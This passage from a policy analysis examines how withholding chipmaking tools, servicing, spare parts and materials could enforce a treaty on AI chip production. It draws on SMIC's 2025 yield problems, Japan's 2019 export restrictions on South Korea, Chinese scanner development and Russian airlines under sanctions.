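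SMIC's technology shows more clearly how its advanced lines have fared. The company was already selling 7-nanometre chips before October 2022, and it has since developed the 5-nanometre process with the high scrap rates described earlier. In August 2026 it was still the only Chinese company able to mass-produce logic chips at 7 nanometres, according to Pan and Baptista, and it was raising its prices. Almost four years without American servicing therefore did not stop SMIC from making advanced chips. The loss of servicing may have slowed production and raised costs, but nobody outside the company can measure by how much.

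SMIC's success also depended on its scanners, which ASML continued to maintain. The evidence shows that a large chipmaker can cope for years without American engineers while the original suppliers still service its most important machines, but it does not show how long SMIC could cope without ASML.

### SMIC's maintenance accident in 2025

SMIC had a serious production problem in early 2025, which some journalists took as the delayed effect of losing American service. *Direct Coverage of SMIC's Earnings Call* (2025), a report on the metals and industry news site SMM, gives the company's own, more limited account. On the May 9 call, co-chief executive Zhao Haijun said that something unexpected during annual maintenance had reduced process precision and yield. He said SMIC had also found, while checking equipment, that some of it did not perform well enough, which made yields fluctuate too.

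SMIC had forecast that its first-quarter revenue would rise 6 to 8 percent, but it rose only 1.8 percent, to $2,247 million. That was $92 million to $137 million, or about 4 to 6 percent, below the forecast. Zhao attributed the shortfall mainly to the production problems. SMIC had sold the affected wafers at lower prices to reassure customers, and Zhao expected the effects to last another four to five months.

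The figures below come from SMIC (2025), its 2026 results and the call transcript in Alpha Spread's *Q2-2025 Earnings Call* (2025). The average price is wafer revenue divided by shipments.

| Quarter | Revenue | Wafers shipped | Average price per wafer | Capacity in use | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | $2,207 million | 1.99 million | $1,025 | 85.5% | 22.6% |
| Q1 2025 | $2,247 million | 2.29 million | $933 | 89.6% | 22.5% |
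| Q2 2025 | $2,209 million | 2.39 million | $874 | 92.5% | 20.4% |
| Q1 2026 | $2,505 million | 2.51 million | $938 | 93.1% | 20.1% |
| Q2 2026 | $3,006 million | 2.87 million | $991 | 93.7% | 25.3% |

SMIC shipped 15 percent more wafers in the quarter of the accident than in the one before, but the average price fell by 9 percent, partly because 8-inch wafers made up a larger share of shipments. The pattern still fits the earlier point that drift can reduce the value of a fab's wafers without reducing their number.

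The damage lasted into the second quarter but was smaller than SMIC had forecast. The company had warned that revenue would fall by 4 to 6 percent, while analysts had expected growth of about 8 percent, according to The Edge Singapore. Revenue fell by 1.7 percent. SMIC still cited production fluctuations as one reason for its lower average price and margin. It forecast revenue growth of 5 to 7 percent for the third quarter.

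Zhao called the accident an isolated event and did not blame missing American service. Reports on the call do not identify the fab, the machine or who was maintaining it, and SMIC's written results do not mention the accident.

The link to sanctions comes from outside SMIC. Tom's Hardware's *China's premier chipmaker SMIC faces chip yield woes* noted that American toolmakers are not allowed to service their advanced tools in China. It argued that SMIC's engineers were not formally qualified to do the work, so accidents might happen. It also suggested that new tools were rushed to the fab without some of the usual testing.

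This explanation is plausible, but the article gets other things wrong. It says SMIC lost revenue because it shipped fewer chips at stable prices, whereas SMIC reported higher shipments and lower prices. It also infers that SMIC moved $30 million to $75 million from research to fixing new tools, but SMIC's management told analysts that research spending fell because the company had temporarily given capacity to urgent orders.

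Fabs with full support also have accidents. In early 2019, TSMC lost about $550 million of revenue in one quarter after using a bad batch of photoresist. A single accident at SMIC therefore cannot show that a lack of service made accidents more likely. SMIC has not published the accident rates needed to test this, either for similar lines with and without American service or for the same lines before and after October 2022.

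If missing service did cause the accident, its severity depends on where it happened. A loss of about $115 million is 5 percent of SMIC's expected quarterly revenue. But if it all fell on one advanced fab that normally brings in 15 percent of the company's revenue, that fab lost about a third of its revenue for the quarter. A treaty body would want to know the loss at the individual fab, but company accounts show only the company-wide loss.

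### Japan's restrictions on South Korea, 2019 to 2023

Japan's dispute with South Korea is the best available case for judging a cut-off of photoresist or hydrogen fluoride, because it involved mature fabs and consumable materials. On July 1, 2019, Japan announced that exporters would need a separate licence for each contract to sell South Korea hydrogen fluoride, photoresist or fluorinated polyimide, a plastic film used mainly in flexible displays. The rule took effect three days later and replaced permits that were valid for three years.

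Japan said it had found problems in how South Korean buyers handled sensitive goods. South Korea saw the measure as retaliation for court rulings that ordered Japanese companies to compensate Koreans for forced labour during the Second World War.

The restriction was narrower than early reports suggested, covering photoresist for EUV but not the resists used for most mass production. CISTEC's *On the Revision of Japan's Application of Export Controls* (2019), from a Japanese export-control body that defended the measure, put the licensed share of photoresist and polyimide exports at under 1 percent. Japan also continued to grant licences. It approved the first shipment in August 2019, reportedly for Samsung, according to Xinhua's *Japan allows 1st export of chemical to S Korea* (2019).

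Even so, the fabs could have run out of materials, because South Korean companies usually held one to two months' supply and a licence review could take up to three months (Shilov, 2019, *Supply of DRAM, NAND & Displays Could Be Disrupted*). An industry source quoted by The Elec thought SK Hynix was in more danger than Samsung, because Samsung had its own warehouse while SK Hynix bought supplies as it needed them. Hydrogen fluoride is toxic, so neither company could easily stockpile it.

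By November 2019, Japan had licensed three shipments of EUV photoresist after reviews of 30 to 40 days, and two of hydrogen fluoride gas after 50 to 90 days. A fab with a 45-day stock of hydrogen fluoride would have to halve its use or find half its supply elsewhere to last through a 90-day review. Liquid hydrogen fluoride took longer. Morita Chemical, one of the main producers, did not resume shipping its high-purity liquid until January 8, 2020, six months after the rule began, according to Kwon's *Japan Grants Additional Permission for Hydrogen Fluoride Exports*.

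According to ETNews, a South Korean technology newspaper, the fabs got through their first 100 days by adjusting their processes to use as little material as possible, reusing some of it, and sending buyers around the world. They also drew on plans begun in late 2018, when they first suspected Japan might restrict exports. Samsung started using hydrogen fluoride that two South Korean companies, Soulbrain and ENF Technology, imported from China and Taiwan, and SK Hynix turned to another local supplier, RAM Technology.

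ETNews reported no setback to production. CISTEC quotes South Korea's industry ministry as saying in October 2019 that it had no reports of actual damage to production. The ministry was then pursuing a complaint against Japan at the World Trade Organization (WTO), so it had a motive to publicise any damage. But it also wanted to show that the country could cope.

Makioka and Zhang (2024), in *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade*, measured the effect on trade. They compared Japan's exports of the three materials to South Korea with its exports of the same materials to other countries and of related products. If all of these would otherwise have moved together, the remaining difference is the effect of the restriction. Their method gives a coefficient β, which converts to a percentage change by

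change = (e^β − 1) × 100

In the third quarter of 2019, Japan's exports of hydrogen fluoride were 96.8 percent lower than they would otherwise have been (β = −3.440). To check that this was not chance, Makioka and Zhang repeated the calculation 1,000 times, each time pretending that Japan had restricted some other product or destination. The real fall stood out clearly from the results of these tests.

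South Korea's total imports of hydrogen fluoride hardly changed relative to its imports of other products, because it bought more from the United States and Taiwan. In 2018, China had supplied 63 percent of its hydrogen fluoride imports by value and Japan 32 percent. These figures include grades too impure for advanced chips, so they overstate how easily a fab could switch. Still, South Korea's fabs kept running after losing nearly all supplies from Japan, because they could find enough elsewhere.

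South Korea's photoresist imports from Japan showed no clear fall, which is unsurprising because Japan's rule covered so little of the trade. But the value of its photoresist imports from Belgium rose by about 950 percent. Most of the rise came from a higher price per kilogram, which suggests that the fabs had started buying EUV resist there. Their supplier was RMQC, a joint venture between the Belgian research centre imec and JSR, one of the Japanese companies that dominate photoresist. Japan's rule thus did not stop fabs from buying from a Japanese company's foreign affiliate. A treaty order to withhold photoresist would need to cover factories that suppliers own abroad.

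Makioka and Zhang also found that South Korea's imports of chipmaking equipment from the Netherlands fell by 98.6 percent in the third quarter of 2019, and those from Germany by 97.4 percent. They suggest that chipmakers delayed importing new tools because they might not have enough chemicals to use them. But the memory market was in a slump, and a few expensive scanners can change the figures for a whole quarter. The quantity of chips that South Korea exported also fell at the end of 2019, but Makioka and Zhang consider this inconclusive because demand was weak.

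Japan relaxed the photoresist rule first, allowing some three-year permits again in December 2019. It did not ease the remaining restrictions until 2023. After South Korea suspended its WTO complaint, officials held three days of talks that March, and the two countries' leaders met on March 16. A week later, Japan made all three materials eligible for bulk permits again, as METI's *Circular Notice on Partial Amendment to the Circular Notice on the Operation* (2023) records. South Korea completed the withdrawal of its complaint the same day, according to The Korea Times (2023). Japan's trade minister said in METI's *Press Conference by Minister Nishimura (Excerpt)* (2023) that Japan had revised its controls, not lifted them.

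By then the fabs had changed suppliers. Asia Economy's *Resolving Supply Uncertainty of Photoresists with 70% Dependency Rate* reported that Japan's share of South Korean hydrogen fluoride imports had fallen from 32.2 percent in 2019 to 7.7 percent in 2022, while its share of photoresist imports had fallen only from 88.3 to 77.4 percent. Soulbrain and other local companies had learned to make very pure hydrogen fluoride, but photoresist proved much harder to replace. An economist quoted in the article estimated that materials bought through other routes had cost 110 or 120 won instead of 100.

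Japan's controls were reversible, and it began granting licences within weeks, but South Korea still built permanent substitutes for the material that was easiest to replace. A treaty penalty could have the same effect, even if suppliers promised to return as soon as the fab complied, because a fab that has lost a supplier once has reason to find another. The next cut-off would then hurt it less.

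Switching suppliers can create a new dependence. By 2026, South Korea's hydrogen fluoride producers got around 90 percent of their raw material from China, according to *Samsung and SK hynix face a hydrofluoric acid cost shock from China* (2026), an article on the small technology site Borecraft. Chinese prices for the basic-grade acid had risen by about 40 percent since January. If the 90 percent figure is right, a treaty body that wanted to withhold hydrogen fluoride from a South Korean fab would now need China's help more than Japan's.

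### From a partial cut-off to a complete one

Adding up the effects in these cases could badly underestimate the damage if every supplier left, because each remaining supplier makes the loss of another easier to bear. Suppose a fab has two sources of hydrogen fluoride, either of which could meet 80 percent of its needs. Losing one would reduce output by 20 percent, but losing both would stop production instead of reducing it by 40 percent.

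Spare capacity can also hide damage. A fab might have enough scanners for 100 wafers an hour and enough etching tools for 115. If the loss of American service disables a tenth of the etching tools, the fab can still etch about 103 wafers an hour, so output stays at 100. If it then loses a tenth of the remaining etching tools, it can etch only about 93, and output falls. SMIC's steady production could therefore mean either that its machines have lasted well or that it has nearly used up its spare capacity, and only data from individual tools could show which.

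The record of Chinese fabs under sanctions may also mislead in the other direction, by overstating how well fabs elsewhere would cope. A partial cut-off gives a fab reason to prepare for a complete one. SMIC and YMTC have had four years to train staff, store parts and find other suppliers, so they would be better prepared for a complete cut-off today than in 2022. A fab in Taiwan, South Korea or the United States that has always had next-day deliveries would probably be less ready.

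The largest gap in the historical evidence concerns EUV scanners. Chinese fabs have none, and ASML kept servicing Samsung's throughout the dispute with Japan. So there is no historical precedent for the fastest decline in the model, in which a fleet runs out of droplet generators within weeks.

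## How fabs learn to maintain tools and replace suppliers

A fab can prepare for a cut-off it expects, and a fab that has already been cut off can reduce the damage from the next one. Preparations range from buying extra spare parts, the easiest because it takes only money, to building a lithography scanner, the hardest, which took ASML decades. Most of the evidence comes from China, where fabs and toolmakers have tried the options in between.

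### Stockpiles and hired engineers

Chinese fabs have stockpiled whole machines. In 2024 they bought €8.92 billion of tools from ASML, or 41 percent of its system sales, according to Nikkei Asia's *Can China build its own ASML?* An executive at a Japanese toolmaker told Nikkei Asia that Chinese customers were buying more than they needed. CNAS puts Chinese purchases from the five largest foreign toolmakers that year at $38 billion, 66 percent more than in 2022.

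No public figures exist for the spare parts these fabs hold. But a fab can take parts from an idle scanner, including lenses and wafer stages that are very hard to get any other way. An immersion scanner costs nearly $90 million, so a fab could store two of almost every part by buying two scanners for about $180 million. A stockpile helps less with photoresist, which spoils, and doesn't help with a fault that nobody in the fab can diagnose.

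To diagnose faults, the fab can hire the local engineers who already service its machines. ChinaTalk expects them to earn more than before, and adds that toolmakers often use subcontractors for field service, which in China would be Chinese companies. A foreign government can order ASML to leave, but neither the government nor ASML has much power over a Chinese engineer who resigns and joins SMIC. Techzine's *How close is China’s EUV project to eliminating ASML’s monopoly?* notes that ASML has no authority to track former employees.

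Hiring a toolmaker's local service staff doesn't give a fab knowledge that those staff never had. ASML sends some specialists from the Netherlands for difficult jobs, and even its experts know only part of the machine. Its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told Nikkei Asia that people who worked on the light source mostly don't know how the optics work. A fab that hired a whole field service team would get people who can swap and adjust modules, but few who could rebuild one.

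### Repair firms and used parts

There is already a large trade in repairing old scanners. *Revitalization through refurbishment* (Powers, 2023) reports that more than 5,000 ASML machines were in use at the end of 2022, about 95 percent of those the company had sold in 30 years. ASML rebuilds around 30 a year, mostly from its old PAS series, and customers can keep mature machines running with refurbished parts. ChinaTalk reports that unauthorised vendors also sell parts throughout the chip industry, sometimes made from leaked designs.

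In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that SMIC and other state-backed Chinese fabs had been upgrading older ASML immersion scanners over the previous year. They used wafer stages, optical elements, sensors and control systems from the secondary market, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines*. Some parts came from machines dismantled outside China and others from suppliers in legal grey areas. Independent engineers, including former lithography specialists, installed and calibrated the parts. The fabs wanted better alignment and higher throughput than ASML's permitted maintenance could provide.

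If the Tom's Hardware report is right, engineers outside ASML can fit a wafer stage, which the columnist Chengwa thought nobody should attempt without factory calibration. That makes it more plausible that parts from each dead scanner could be used for two repairs, as assumed in the model fleet. But the report doesn't give the number of machines, alignment measurements or yields. ASML could still do basic maintenance in China at the time, so the refits don't show what engineers could do without it.

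Weaker evidence suggests that Chinese engineers still need suppliers' help. In October 2025 The National Interest, an American magazine, reported that Chinese engineers had damaged an older ASML machine while taking it apart to copy it, and had then asked ASML for help. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Damaged DUV Machine in Reverse-Engineering, Called ASML for Help* (2025) repeated the story, but the only evidence is the magazine's unnamed sources, so it supports only tentative conclusions. The accident is plausible, though, and after a cut-off ASML could not have helped the engineers.

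Used parts are also scarce. If the 5,000 machines still in use are 95 percent of those sold, only about 260 have gone out of use in 30 years, and most of those were probably older than immersion scanners. So a fab that wants used immersion parts usually needs someone to give up a working machine. Few countries have as many to spare as China, which has about 343 ASML immersion scanners, according to Huxiu's *荷兰政府反对美国MATCH法案 称其威胁ASML并反对域外管辖* (2026). The trade in used EUV equipment barely exists, and every machine that ASML had refurbished by late 2023 was a DUV model.

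Tom's Hardware points out that officials struggle to tell a like-for-like replacement from an upgrade. A complete cut-off would avoid that problem by stopping both, but treaty members would still have to track used scanners and their main modules, which few governments do now.

### Domestic parts and materials

Chinese toolmakers supplied 35 percent of the equipment that Chinese fabs bought in 2025, up from about 10 percent three years earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026). The share passed 40 percent in etching and deposition and reached 25 percent in measuring tools. In lithography it was 18 percent, mostly machines for older chips and for packaging. Since the end of 2025, fabs that add capacity have had to buy at least half of the equipment from domestic suppliers.

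YMTC bought roughly half of its equipment from American suppliers before the 2022 controls and is now planning fabs with mostly Chinese tools, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). Nikkei Asia's sources said that SMIC and CXMT had both lost significant yield by using domestic equipment but continued their trials.

An engineer at Naura, the Chinese toolmaker, told Nikkei Asia that fabs share the data and settings from their foreign machines so that local companies can tune their own machines. If a cut-off let the foreign tools drift, Chinese toolmakers would lose a standard that helps them improve their tools.

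China is much further behind in materials than in etching. According to the AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, Chinese producers supply less than 1 percent of the photoresist for DUV scanners that use argon fluoride or the older krypton fluoride lasers, and have barely begun research on EUV resist. This supports the earlier judgement that photoresist is the most vulnerable material. A Chinese fab that could make its own etching parts and had hired all of ASML's local engineers might still have to stop production for lack of photoresist.

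Scanner parts are harder to judge because companies announce percentages without saying what they measure. DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026) reported that SMEE, China's oldest scanner maker, claimed in November that more than 90 percent of the key components in its chip-printing machines were domestic. The remaining tenth could include the most important parts, such as the lens. The most advanced machine SMEE had in mass production in 2025 was a dry 90-nanometre scanner, far less advanced than AI chips require. Nikkei Asia quoted an equipment executive whose client had kept an SMEE machine for a year without getting it to work properly.

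A Chinese replacement part must also fit the foreign machine. Beijing RSLaser could make a laser that works well in a Chinese scanner, but a fab could not use it to repair an ASML scanner unless it matched ASML's mountings, control signals and narrow band of wavelengths. No public test shows that an RSLaser laser does.

### Chinese scanners

China began making immersion DUV scanners in small numbers in 2026. A source told Reuters that the manufacturer is Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, a state-owned company that absorbed teams from SMEE and from Yuliangsheng, a start-up with links to Huawei. According to the report, carried in The Straits Times as *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), the company planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT were due to receive the first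 ones. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported in July that Aishengna had already delivered five.

The scanner reportedly prints 28-nanometre-class features in one exposure and could reach 7 nanometres through multipatterning. Aishengna has not published the scanner's speed or alignment accuracy. ASML's best immersion scanner exposes 330 wafers an hour and aligns layers to within 2.5 nanometres. Analysts at JP Morgan cautioned that making a few tools is different from making tools that stay accurate and reliable over thousands of wafers.

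If China made 20 immersion scanners a year, it would need about 17 years to replace its 343 ASML machines. A treaty penalty, unlike an industry-wide export control, would fall on one fab. A single year's output could equip a fab that needs 20 scanners, if the machines worked as well as ASML's and the government gave that fab priority.

For now, though, the same suppliers could also stop production of the Chinese scanners. Japanese companies make many of the critical components, and Tom's Hardware reports that late deliveries limited 2026 output to about five machines. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the leading Chinese design also uses Zeiss projection lenses. Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. If both statements are true, the Chinese maker has no regular source of lenses.

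Chinese EUV lithography is much further away. In December 2025 Reuters described a prototype in Shenzhen that filled nearly a whole factory floor and generated EUV light but had not made a working chip. Modern Diplomacy's *Inside China’s Secret Push to Build Its Own Extreme UV Chip Machine* reports that its builders salvaged components from older ASML machines and used restricted parts from Nikon and Canon. About 100 recent graduates take components apart and reassemble them. A camera records each desk, and the graduates receive a bonus for success. In October 2026 Huawei's Richard Yu confirmed that China was developing its own EUV lithography, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026).

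Chinese EUV light sources still lag well behind commercial ones. In October the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex unveiled a 15-watt prototype that it said was 90 percent domestic. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, put mass production three to five years away. ASML's production sources deliver about 600 watts, so Langdao Silex's would take roughly 40 times as long to expose a wafer with the same photoresist. A group at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reached around 100 watts by another method. A third team, led by the former ASML scientist Lin Nan, converts 3.42 percent of its laser's energy into EUV light, while a commercial machine needs about 5.5 percent.

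Chinese institutions have reasons to exaggerate such results. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* argues that local governments, universities and firms use good news to compete for money and recognition from Beijing. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in South Korea, suspects that China also wants to persuade the United States that its controls are futile. In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026), Ahn said China had announced an argon fluoride scanner years ago, but there was still no word of a fab using it in mass production.

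Forecasts that try to look past the announcements disagree about DUV more than about EUV:

| Forecast | Immersion DUV | EUV | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| UBS, 2026 | High-volume manufacturing in two to five years | No viable alternative to ASML within a decade | Patents for light sources and lasers |
| AI Futures Project, June 2026 | 7-nanometre-capable machines in large-scale use by the mid-2030s | Large-scale use in the late 2030s | ASML's development times |
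| Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, March 2026 | Fully domestic machines by 2030 | Pre-commercial machines by 2030 | Public prediction |
| People close to the EUV project, December 2025 | None given | First working chips by 2030, against an official goal of 2028 | Inside knowledge |

UBS, the Swiss bank, compared patents and judged that China stands about where ASML stood in 2004. The AI Futures Project added the time that a step took in the rest of the industry to the date when China began it:

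Chinese date = Chinese start + (industry finish − industry start)

The first DUV research tool appeared in 1988, and TSMC began 7-nanometre production with immersion scanners 30 years later, in 2018. SMEE started in 2002, so the same interval would bring it to that stage in 2032. Counting instead from the first DUV scanner each company sold (1991 for ASML and 2011 for SMEE) gives 2038. A second method, which treats Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype as equal to an ASML machine of 2007, gives 2033 to 2036. For EUV, the two methods together give 2037 to 2044.

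These dates are based almost entirely on one company's history. China may move faster because it already knows that EUV works and which approaches failed, can hire people who have done the work, and has AI tools that ASML lacked. But its suppliers are less experienced, and its fabs have avoided domestic scanners whenever they could buy ASML's. The two DUV forecasts also predict different milestones, since a factory could produce many immersion scanners before any of them made 7-nanometre chips reliably.

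Both forecasts imply that a threat to withhold DUV support from Chinese fabs will become ineffective years before a threat to withhold EUV support from fabs elsewhere does. The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade* draws a similar conclusion about Dutch export licences. A treaty that came into force in 2028 might have leverage over China's scanners for anywhere from a few years to ten.

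### Russian airlines after 2022

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments almost completely cut off its airlines by banning sales of aircraft, parts and maintenance. Airbus and Boeing also ended their support. Russian airlines had about 980 passenger jets at the time, 515 of them leased from foreign firms. Russia kept most of the leased jets and put them on its own register.

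Russian airlines then took the same early steps as Chinese fabs. Reuters reported in August 2022 that Aeroflot was stripping parts from grounded jets, including a nearly new Airbus A350. In its plan, the government assumed that using some aircraft for parts would keep the rest flying through 2025. Airlines also kept importing parts through other countries, and Reuters found at least $1.2 billion worth in customs records for May 2022 to June 2023. In 2023 Aeroflot sent an Airbus to Iran for repairs.

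Russian airlines carried about 111 million passengers in 2021, 95 million in 2022 and about 112 million in 2024. These totals are a poor measure of the fleet's condition, since Russians lost many foreign routes and airlines could fly their remaining jets more. The newest aircraft were affected most. By late 2024, Russian newspapers reported that about half of the country's A320neo-family jets were grounded, mainly because nobody could overhaul their engines. In 2022 Russia planned to build more than 1,000 airliners by 2030, but it delivered very few in the next three years.

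Safety worsened less than many people had feared. In September 2023 a Ural Airlines Airbus with a hydraulic fault ran short of fuel and landed in a field, and everyone survived. An Antonov An-24 crash killed 48 people in July 2025, but Western sanctions are an unlikely cause because the aircraft was Soviet-built and almost 50 years old. Journalists counted more engine failures and other incidents in 2024 than in 2023, though their counts depend on what airlines and regulators disclose.

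An airline has advantages that a fab lacks. Thousands of jets of the same Airbus and Boeing models fly elsewhere, which supports a worldwide trade in parts and repairs, and a jet can fly to a foreign workshop. Manufacturers also write their manuals for airlines and independent workshops to use. A scanner has to be repaired in the fab, only a few companies understand it, and a replacement part may need aligning to within nanometres. A fab without suppliers would therefore probably do no better than Russia's airlines have.

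But a fab can take risks that an airline cannot, because running a laser past its limits ruins some wafers, while running an engine past its limits may kill people. Russia also had friendly countries to buy from. A fab under a treaty penalty would have fewer if most chip-making states had joined the treaty, though its government would have a stronger incentive than Russia's did to find them.

### Whether a servicing ban speeds up Chinese substitutes

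ASML argues that a ban would be counterproductive. According to Huxiu, Fouquet says China would build an independent maintenance industry and ASML would permanently lose its influence. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, told reporters in October that the MATCH Act would speed up competing Chinese technology (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). ASML has a large financial stake in avoiding a ban. Bank of America estimated that a complete ban on immersion sales and servicing would cut its revenue by 14 to 15 percent.

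CNAS replies that China has sought its own chip industry for more than a decade, and that new restrictions won't change that goal. But they could slow China's progress, because it has a limited number of advanced lithography engineers. Without ASML's help, China would have to choose between having them repair old scanners and having them design new ones.

CNAS is right about the government but less convincing about the fabs. Beijing backed SMEE from 2002, but for two decades Chinese chipmakers barely used its scanners because ASML's were better. Export controls made them more willing to try domestic tools. A Chinese equipment executive told Nikkei Asia that chipmakers now had "no choice" but to keep giving these tools a chance, even at some risk to production. New scanners need testing in a working fab more than anything else, so a ban could speed up substitution by making fabs more willing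 to use domestic tools, even if the government's goal stayed the same.

The shortage of engineers would slow Chinese scanner development, but perhaps by less than CNAS suggests. Most field service engineers could not move from replacing pumps to designing lenses. Repair shops and scanner makers would compete most for the specialists who can rebuild a wafer stage or correct a laser, though those specialists would also learn from the repairs. On balance, a ban would probably slow Chinese scanner development for the first year or two. After that, the lessons from repairs and the guaranteed customers could outweigh the lost time. Nobody has published an estimate of when that would happen.

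A treaty penalty would give a fab less reason than a permanent ban to commit itself to a worse scanner, but only if the fab believed that ASML would return within months. A promise to that effect is hard to believe while the same governments restrict the same supplies for other reasons.

### Why each use weakens the next

A fab doesn't need to plan a violation to prepare for a cut-off. It may fear a mistaken finding, or a political dispute that has nothing to do with AI chips. Let h be its estimate of the chance of a cut-off in any year, D the part of the loss that preparation would prevent, and c the yearly cost of preparing. Preparation pays when

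h × D > c

Suppose a cut-off would cost the fab $6 billion, and spending $100 million a year on spares, training and second suppliers would reduce this to $3 billion. Then D is $3 billion, and preparing is worthwhile if the fab puts the risk of a cut-off above 3.3 percent a year. In the earlier example, a cut-off deterred cheating only if the fab stood to lose more than $4 billion, so the threat would deter this fab only if it had not prepared.

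A standing threat can push h past that point even if nobody carries it out. An actual cut-off raises h for the fab that lost its supplies and for every other fab that hears about it. The effect lasts after relations improve, because a fab keeps the engineers it has trained and the second supplier it has qualified. South Korea's chipmakers, for example, did not return to Japanese hydrogen fluoride when Japan eased its controls.

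Fabs replace the easiest items first, so a penalty that once relied on withholding ten supplies might eventually rely on three or four. If those include photoresist or EUV collectors, the penalty could still be severe. It would also be less flexible, because the treaty body would have only its harshest measures left.

Supplier governments can slow this down by keeping h low for fabs that obey. They could cut off supplies only on the basis of published findings, restore supplies quickly, and compensate a fab after a mistake. Above all, they would have to stop using the same supplies as leverage in trade disputes. The United States has tightened its controls on Chinese fabs for years, for reasons unrelated to any quota, so those fabs' estimate of h is probably already well above one in thirty.

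### Limits on spare-part stocks

A treaty could try to preserve the threat by capping the spares each fab may hold. The difficulty is that an honest fab needs some spares to run at all. If it uses an average of μ parts while it waits for a delivery, and failures come at random, the chance that it needs more than its k spares is

P(more than k) = 1 − e^(−μ) × (1 + μ + μ²/2! + … + μᵏ/k!)

Suppose a fab uses 20 parts a year that only its suppliers can provide, or an average of 1.67 a month. If deliveries take a month, five interchangeable spares keep the chance of a shortage below 1 percent. At that rate of use, five spares would last three months after a cut-off. With next-day delivery, one spare also keeps the chance below 1 percent, and it would last less than three weeks. A cap on spares could therefore remove most of the delay before a cut-off affects the fab, if suppliers kept delivering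 almost immediately to fabs in good standing.

However, if the fab needs ten different kinds of part, it will want at least one spare of each. It would then hold ten spares, as in the model fleet, and the cap would achieve little. A treaty body would have to limit each kind separately, with the tightest limits on parts whose failure stops a scanner immediately.

Hidden stocks are another problem. Suppliers' sales records show how many new modules a fab has received, but not how many used or copied ones it has acquired. Idle scanners would also have to count as stock. China would start with whatever it has already bought. Inspectors would have trouble finding small parts in a country with hundreds of fabs and warehouses, and a cap on stocks cannot limit what engineers know.

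Governments would resist limits on spare parts even if they had no plans to cheat, because a fab with three weeks of spares is easy to coerce and can lose production to an earthquake, a strike or a closed airport. The limits would make China's fabs more dependent on countries that already restrict their supplies, so China would be unlikely to agree unless fabs in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States accepted the same limits. Suppliers could hold larger reserves in a third country under joint control, which would protect fabs against accidents without giving them the parts in advance.

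Stock limits look most practical for EUV modules. ASML controls the supply, inspectors could check each scanner's rate of module use against its pulse count, and there is hardly any second-hand trade through which a fab could secretly get more. The limits would come too late for immersion scanners in China, because the spares, the surplus machines and many of the engineers are already there.

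## Matching the size of the cut-off to the violation

A fab that makes 5 percent too many AI chips should lose less than one that makes twice its quota. Suppliers can adjust the penalty by choosing which items to withhold and for how long. Neither choice gives fine control, because the mildest measures barely affect the chips a fab already makes, the harsher ones affect everything the fab makes, and the loss grows much faster than the length of the cut-off.

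### A ladder of measures

McGuire points out that American controls on Chinese fabs already range from a country-wide ban on certain advanced tools to a ban on servicing advanced fabs. The Commerce Department can also tighten restrictions on a single plant. In late 2023 it sent suppliers dozens of letters suspending their permission to sell to SMIC South, SMIC's most advanced plant. The Japan Times (2024), carrying a Reuters report, said this stopped millions of dollars' worth of materials and parts from at least one company, Entegris. According to the South China Morning Post's *US targets China's top chipmaking plant after Huawei Mate 60 Pro*, Entegris held a valid export licence and stopped shipping when it received its letter.

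A treaty body could put similar measures in rough order of harshness:

| Measure | When output falls | Severity | Ease of reversal | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No upgrades | It doesn't | Slight | Very easy | Very little |
| No new tools | Not until old tools wear out | Slight for a stable fab, heavy for a growing one | Easy, though the fab may have to queue for tools | Toolmakers lose sales |
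| Rationed parts | When spares run short | Adjustable | Fairly easy | Buyers of all the fab's chips |
| No engineers | At the first fault local staff cannot fix | Moderate, less if the fab hires the engineers | Harder, since the engineers may have found other jobs | Buyers of all the fab's chips |
| No materials | When stocks run out | Can stop the whole fab | Deliveries can restart quickly, but unfinished wafers may be lost | Greatest and most sudden |

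Refusing new tools works best against a fab that is expanding. In April 2026 the Commerce Department halted shipments of tools and materials to two plants run by Hua Hong, China's second-largest chipmaker. One of them was probably still under construction. The Standard's *US orders chip equipment companies to halt some shipments* reported that suppliers could lose billions of dollars in sales, particularly if a plant was new or retooling for more advanced chips. It added that Hua Hong might find substitutes from foreign or Chinese toolmakers.

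Rationing is the easiest measure to adjust. Each of the 20 scanners in the model fleet needs one part a year that only the supplier can provide. If the supplier delivers ten parts a year instead of 20, the fab's ten spares cover the shortfall for one year. The fleet then gradually shrinks to ten scanners, the number that ten parts a year can keep running. A full cut-off would eventually idle all 20. But a mild ration works very slowly. Delivering 19 parts a year would eventually idle one scanner, which suits a 5 percent overrun, but the spares would cover the shortfall for ten years. For a mild ration to work sooner, the treaty body would first have to make the fab surrender its spares.

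Withdrawing engineers can reduce a fab's output more in the first year than withholding parts. In the earlier example, longer repairs cut a scanner's availability from 95 to 83 percent, a loss of an eighth of its working time. A fab that makes 240,000 wafers a year would lose 30,000, and the losses would start almost at once. A treaty body therefore couldn't assume that each step up the ladder does more damage than the one below.

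### Duration decides the severity

Suppose a fab with the model fleet makes 240,000 wafers a year and exceeds its AI chip limit by 12,000 wafers, or 5 percent of its output. If output is proportional to the number of working scanners, each scanner accounts for 12,000 wafers a year. The penalty would then have to idle one scanner for one year to offset the excess exactly.

A full cut-off of parts would reduce the fab's output by about 26,000 wafers in the first year, twice the overrun, and by about 148,000 in the second, twelve times the overrun. The next table gives the running total of lost wafers, with and without parts salvaged from scanners that have stopped working.

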